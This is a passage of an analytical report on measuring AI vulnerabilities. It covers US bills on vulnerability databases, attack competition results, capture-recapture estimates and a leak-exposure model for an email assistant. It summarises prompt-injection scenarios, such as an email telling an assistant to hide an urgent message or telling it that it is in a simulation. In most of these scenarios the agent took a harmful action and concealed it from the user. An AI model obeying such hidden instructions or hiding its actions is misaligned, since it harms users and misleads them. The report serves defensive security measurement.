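Members of Congress have tried more than once to bring AI into the existing system for tracking vulnerabilities. In 2024, Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required NIST to update the NVD to cover AI vulnerabilities, and CISA to either update the CVE Program to do the same or create a new process. In the House, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act would also have required NIST to add AI vulnerabilities to the NVD. The House science committee approved it in September 2024, but neither bill became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

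The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, from July 2025, took a lighter approach, making recommendations without changing the CVE Program's rules. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026), the plan recommended an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, where critical infrastructure operators would exchange warnings. It also encouraged people to share known AI vulnerabilities through existing channels. Six months later, Palo Alto Networks still described the centre as yet to be established.

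Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, supports the plan. It wants a catalogue that also covers backdoored models and poisoned datasets, which it says fall outside the CVE Program's traditional scope. This is a real gap, although the current rules let a CNA assign an identifier to a tampered copy of a legitimate product.

The latest attempt is H.R. 9333, a House bill from June 2026. McGregor says it aims to define the whole range of terms, from vulnerabilities and hazards to accidents and misuse, and to create a path to federal incident reporting, beginning with voluntary steps. Common definitions would help with many counting problems. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

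A law requiring the NVD to include AI vulnerabilities would achieve less now than in 2024, because NIST no longer tries to complete every record. Legislators would also have to decide whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability. If they left that decision to the CNAs, OpenAI could continue to exclude jailbreaks, and the new AI section would contain much the same flaws in ordinary code that the database already lists.

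### How counts affect the companies that report

A government buyer who ranked AI companies by known break-ins would have preferred Anthropic to OpenAI on 29 July 2026, but OpenAI to Anthropic two days later, because Anthropic had by then announced three break-ins. Meta would have ranked better than both until early August, and Google until September. The models had not changed between these dates, so the ranking would have favored whichever company had disclosed the least.

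Companies already have a reason to avoid keeping detailed internal records of harm because, as McGregor points out, plaintiffs' lawyers would like to find them. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. McGregor thinks companies are collecting complaints and bug reports that serve some of the same purposes as incident records, without calling them incidents. A public ranking by incident count would give companies' lawyers another argument against keeping records.

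McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, because the institutions for handling security reports already exist and the politics are easier. This is probably the most practical route, but it would leave out most of what his database records, since scams, fake political videos and invented legal citations are rarely security failures. Piao and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they compared 320 events with vendors' disclosure policies. McGregor asks governments to label counts of security incidents as such, so that nobody mistakes them for a total of all harm from AI.

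Supporters of incident collections can fairly reply that a list can be useful without being complete. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, stopped all its hacking tests the same day and identified three breaches the next day. It then encouraged other laboratories to search their own records. A description of one failure prompted all this, and it was detailed enough for Anthropic to recognise that it might have the same problem.

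Collections can also show which kinds of harm deserve a closer look. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes, such as child safety, cyberattacks and synthetic media, and separates those with a growing share of coverage from those with an intermittent or declining one. Using shares partly corrects for the growth in AI news, but a surge in one theme lowers the shares of the others, so a declining share for health wouldn't show that medical AI had become safer. A regulator could still use a growing theme to decide where to send investigators, who could then find out how many people the problem affects.

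Regulators who want to compare laboratories could ask each one how many test runs it searched, how it searched them, and how many of those runs reached a real system. A laboratory that had searched none would have to say so, and its count of zero incidents would no longer look like a good result.

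## Estimating exposure when the count is incomplete

Lists of vulnerabilities and incidents do not show how often an attack on an AI system would succeed. Testers can measure this by attacking the system themselves, and the organisers of two public competitions have done so on a large scale.

### Attack competitions

Gray Swan, an AI security company, held a competition in March and April 2025 with support from the UK AI Security Institute. Almost 2,000 people, competing for $171,800 in prizes, tried to make AI agents break their rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated settings, and more than 62,000 succeeded.

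That is a success rate of about 3.4%, but the organisers' summaries differ widely. A talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, gave a success rate of 100%, meaning that people broke every model on every task, and also a rate of one violation in 25 chats. Gray Swan gave rates of 1.47% to 6.49% for individual models. A table in the paper gives an overall rate of 12.7%. This is higher than the rate for any single model, so the table's denominator must be smaller than the number of attempts. In the same table, instructions hidden in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time, and instructions typed directly into the chat 5.7%.

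A later competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), tested only hidden instructions. One of its 41 scenarios closely resembles the invoice trick. In it, a marketing email tells an assistant to mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, the agent had to take the harmful action and then give the user a final answer that didn't reveal it.

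The 464 participants made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models. They could see how the agent responded before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted 67,634. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, so a company could truthfully advertise a failure rate of 0.5% while a competitor reported that the same model failed in 35% of scenarios.

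### One model, many success rates

Other tests of Opus 4.5 gave different results again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the model's performance on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks. Anthropic ran its own test on browser agents, using an automated attacker that could adapt over 100 tries in each environment.

| Test of Opus 4.5 | Success rate |
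|---|---|
| Public competition, all attempts | 0.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, one try | 4.7% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, ten tries | 33.6% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 100 tries | 63% |
| Anthropic's browser test, model alone | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's browser test, with improved safeguards | 1.4% |

If each try on the Gray Swan benchmark had an independent 4.7% chance of working, at least one of 100 tries would succeed about 99% of the time. The measured rate was 63%, which suggests that some targets can't be broken by repeated tries alone.

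The setting can matter even more than persistence. VentureBeat reports that an attack on the next version, Opus 4.6, failed all 200 times in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical desktop, 17.8% of first attempts worked. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Two customers using the same model could have very different exposure.

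Exposure also depends on the attacker's skill. In *Conartist* (2026), two automated attackers targeted the same models, and within three tries one reached a success rate of 32.12% and the other 17.71%. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, found that single-message tests ranked models differently from tests with longer conversations. They work for Cisco, which sells security products, but the finding is plausible because a model that refuses once might comply later.

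Newer models have done better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The browser result can't rule out a low success rate, because if attacks could succeed in 2.3% of similar scenarios, a sample of 129 would still contain no successes about 5% of the time.

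### Why a test rate is not a field rate

Participants in the second competition could read the whole conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. A criminal would usually have to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to this kind of attack, and warn against reading them as the frequency of real-world attacks.

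The competition rates include every failed draft, but a criminal can test drafts on his own account and send only the one that works. The success rate per email in a real campaign could therefore be higher than the competition rate, so even the upper bound may be too low. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed a selection of successful attacks against every model, the success rate was 2.5% for Opus 4.5 and 53% for Qwen3 VL, the weakest model.

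The cost of finding a working attack usefully supplements the success rate. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), seven professional testers spent 144 hours on 2,894 attack strategies, at a total cost of about $20,000. They found 386 that worked against at least one model, at about $52 each. That is cheap for a fraudster who can reuse the attack on thousands of people.

A test also can't show how many attacks real users face, and no AI vendor seems to publish that figure.

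### Capture-recapture

A test reveals some weaknesses and misses others. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch, tag and release some fish, then catch a second batch. If a sixth of the second batch have tags, the first catch was probably about a sixth of all the fish.

Suppose team A finds 60 weaknesses in the email assistant and team B, working separately, finds 50, of which ten are also on team A's list. Team A had found ten of team B's 50, or a fifth, so its 60 are probably about a fifth of the total:

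estimated total = 60 × 50 ÷ 10 = 300

The teams have found 60 + 50 − 10 = 100 different weaknesses between them, which leaves about 200 unseen.

The estimate depends heavily on the overlap. If the teams had shared five weaknesses it would be 600, and if they had shared 20 it would be 150. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives a version by the statistician Douglas Chapman, which corrects for small numbers:

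estimated total = (60 + 1) × (50 + 1) ÷ (10 + 1) − 1 = 282

The usual 95% interval around Chapman's estimate runs from about 150 to 410. Even with an interval this wide, the maker can conclude that its testers have probably missed many weaknesses.

*Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains that the method assumes every weakness is equally likely to be found, and that one team finding a weakness doesn't change the other's chance of finding it. Neither assumption holds in security testing.

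Shared methods lower the estimate. If both teams used the same AI model, 40 of their findings might be the same, and the estimate would be 60 × 50 ÷ 40 = 75. The teams would have found 70 of these, so the assistant would seem to have only five undiscovered weaknesses. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, warns that relying on one model limits coverage because the model tends to examine code the same way each time.

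Specialised teams push the estimate up because they share fewer findings. If team A tested the web server and team B tested the model's behaviour, they might share only two findings, and the estimate would be 1,500. With no shared findings, the basic formula gives no estimate at all. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), which compares AI agents with a conventional code scanner from the security company Snyk, shows how specialised two finders can be. Claude Opus 4.6 found all the SQL injection flaws that the scanner had found, but only 8% of the missing resource limits and none of the insecure connections. An analyst could estimate each type of flaw separately, but some types would have too little overlap to use.

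False findings also inflate the estimate. If team B reported 25 false weaknesses along with its 50 real ones, the estimate would rise from 300 to 450, because nobody else would find the false ones.

### When two weaknesses are the same

Capture-recapture fails if the analyst can't tell whether two teams have found the same weakness, which is often unclear when their jailbreaks are worded differently. If the analyst recognises only five of ten real matches, the estimate doubles from 300 weaknesses to 600.

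Dziemian and colleagues found 63 successful attacks built on one template, which told the agent it was in a simulation with a control panel. These attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An analyst could count them as one weakness, nine, 21 or 63. The researchers grouped similar attacks using a similarity score with a cutoff of 0.8, while the 2025 competition's researchers used 0.9. A stricter cutoff splits the attacks into more groups, which changes the number of weaknesses and the overlap.

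One solution is to count harmful actions with fixed definitions, such as "a hidden instruction makes the assistant forward private mail". Two teams can then agree on whether they have found the same problem, even if they used different words to trigger it. The estimate would cover harmful actions, but not how many wordings can cause each one.

### Evidence on overlap

Researchers have used capture-recapture on software for decades. An early study by Stephen Eick and colleagues applied it to 13 reviews of software requirements and designs, but nobody knew the true number of defects, so the study couldn't show whether the estimates were right.

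Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method where the true number of actions was known. The study replayed AI agents' recorded sessions while parts of the logging system failed, then estimated the total number of actions, including those that no log had recorded. The method compared the activity logs with the final state of the system, such as which files had changed. Its 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 valid runs. When the estimate used only two activity logs that had failed at the same time, the interval contained the true number in ten runs, and the estimate was too low by an average of 54 actions out of roughly 300 to 350.

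In a separate experiment with simulated losses, Theodoro matched log entries by what each action did rather than by an exact identifier. In one environment, the share of intervals containing the true number fell from about 95% to 40%, and nothing in the output signaled a problem. These results come from log entries, not weaknesses, but they suggest that two different kinds of searcher are far more useful than two similar ones, and that poor matching can make an estimate badly wrong without anyone noticing.

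For real security flaws, the best data come from web browsers. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) examined more than 31,000 reports about Firefox and Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser. Of the flaws in stable releases, 8.63% in Chromium and 9.27% in Firefox were reported independently by at least two people.

Such a low overlap can have causes other than an enormous number of hidden flaws. Once a vendor fixes a flaw, nobody can find it again in the new version, which lowers the overlap and raises the estimate. The vendors' own staff and outside researchers also tended to find different types of flaw. The estimate can also be too low. Many repeat reports came within days of the first, which Atefi and colleagues take as a sign of a limited pool of easy bugs. If everyone finds the easy bugs, the overlap is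 high and the estimate leaves out the hard ones.

Those data end in September 2022, before AI tools became good at finding bugs. In April 2026 Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, said in a comment quoted by Willison that duplicate reports were arriving daily, which had never happened before. Greg Kroah-Hartman wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Greg KH, 2026) that different groups were reporting the same issue within a few days. Linux kernel documentation now tells people to treat any bug they found with AI as public, because others often find it on the same day.

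More duplicate reports produce a lower estimate of how many bugs remain. But if the finders all use similar tools, the duplicates mainly show which bugs those tools find easily, so the estimate is better treated as a minimum.

### An exposure estimate for an email agent

Suppose a company gives the invented email assistant to 10,000 employees and wants to know how many sensitive messages prompt injection might leak in a year. It can multiply five inputs:

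leaked messages = mailboxes × hostile emails per mailbox × success rate × share not blocked × messages reached per success

The numbers below are invented, but the success rates roughly match the first two Opus 4.5 results in the earlier table. The range for other controls is also realistic, since Anthropic's safeguards stopped about 80% of otherwise successful attacks in its browser test of Opus 4.5, but less than 30% by the 200th attempt in the desktop test of Opus 4.6.

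| Input | Low case | Middle case | High case | Leaks if only this input is low | Leaks if only this input is high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailboxes | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Hostile emails per mailbox each year | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 200 | 20,000 |
| Success rate | 0.5% | 2% | 5% | 500 | 5,000 |
| Share blocked by other controls | 80% | 50% | 30% | 800 | 2,800 |
| Messages reached per success | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | 500 | 10,000 |
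| Messages leaked per year | 5 | 2,000 | 350,000 | | |

In the middle case, 1,000 hostile emails arrive, 20 would fool the assistant, and other controls stop 10 of those. The remaining 10 expose 200 messages each. The low case gives one leak of 50 messages every 10 years.

The high case is 70,000 times the low one, but the inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes together. If each range covers 90% of the plausible values, and the inputs vary independently on a multiplicative scale, the total has about a 90% chance of being between 60 and 28,000. The inputs may not be independent, though, because criminals will probably send more hostile emails if those emails work well.

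The number of hostile emails is the largest source of uncertainty. It changes the result 100-fold, compared with 20-fold for reachable messages, tenfold for the success rate and 3.5-fold for other controls. The company would therefore learn more by searching its old mail for hidden instructions than by commissioning another test of the model.

Suppose each mailbox receives 10,000 emails a year, and a search of one million old emails finds ten with hidden instructions. That is 0.1 such emails per mailbox per year, with a plausible range of about 0.05 to 0.18. This estimate would shrink the gap between the low and high cases from 70,000-fold to about 2,700-fold. The search would miss some well-hidden instructions, so the company should treat the result as a minimum.

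The company can control what the assistant reads, though not how many hostile emails criminals send. Reducing the number of messages the assistant can reach from 200 to 50 would cut the expected leak by three-quarters, whatever the other inputs are.

### Wider records of flaws

Better public records would give analysts more evidence. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes recording "flaws", meaning unexpected model behaviour outside "the defined intent and scope of the model design". The vendor would state the intent and scope in a model card, a document describing the model's purpose and known limits. Someone reporting a flaw would supply example inputs and outputs and explain how they contradict the card. If the vendor rejected the report, the reporter could appeal to an independent panel, which could also examine confidential data from the vendor.

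If a hiring assistant's card promised equal treatment, this definition could cover unfair ranking of applicants, which CVSS would score at zero. It also gives vendors a reason to promise very little. A vendor whose card said only that the model generates text would have few recorded flaws, while one that promised specific error rates could have hundreds. Cattell and colleagues would partly deal with this by extending a card's scope when many people use the model for something the vendor hadn't listed. Even so, a comparison of two vendors' flaw counts would have to account for what each had promised.

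In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed standard reports for AI flaws. A common format could make it easier to recognise when two people have reported the same behaviour, especially if it recorded the model version, the exact inputs and how often the behaviour occurred. That would help with capture-recapture and with removing duplicates.

The AI Vulnerability Database, AVID, already defines vulnerabilities broadly, sorting problems into security, ethics and performance, and also by the stage of development at which they arise. One entry describes a model whose assessment of the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" varied with the country. But a broad definition achieves little if few people submit entries. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, AVID showed only ten reports alongside its 40 vulnerabilities in early 2026.

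### Whether wider definitions would flood a register

The main objection to counting flaws is that there would be too many. Cattell and colleagues accept that ordinary model errors would make up a large share of reports. A chatbot that gave a billion answers a day and got one in 10,000 wrong would make 100,000 errors daily. A register that listed each one would be useless, and the few dangerous flaws would be hard to find among them.

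Even under a narrow definition, reports can overwhelm reviewers, as they did for the Linux kernel. Tarreau said reports had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day. Most of the new reports were correct, but the team still had to bring in more maintainers. In May 2026, Linux creator Linus Torvalds called the private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because so many people were reporting the same bugs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*.

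This objection is strong against recording every bad answer, but much weaker against recording patterns. Cattell and colleagues point out that a spam filter's maker learns very little from one email that gets through, while a reliable method of getting past the filter is worth reporting. They also want software to check whether reported behaviour can be reproduced. A register could have one entry for each behaviour, with the measured failure rate and the number of attempts, and single errors could go to the vendor as feedback. Somebody would still have to pay people to decide which behaviours belong together.

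### What a published statistic should state

A published figure for AI vulnerabilities, incidents or successful attacks should state:

- what one unit is, and how the analyst grouped duplicates
- whether the flaws are in AI products or in other software that AI tools searched
- the sources, the dates and the rule for including a record
- the kinds of problem left out, such as jailbreaks, flaws in hosted services and silent fixes
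- the denominator, such as attempts, submissions, scenarios or users
- for a test, the model version, the setting, the safeguards, what the attacker knew and how many tries were allowed
- who searched, with which tools, and how far independent teams' findings overlapped
- for an estimate of harm, the low and high cases and the input that changes the result most
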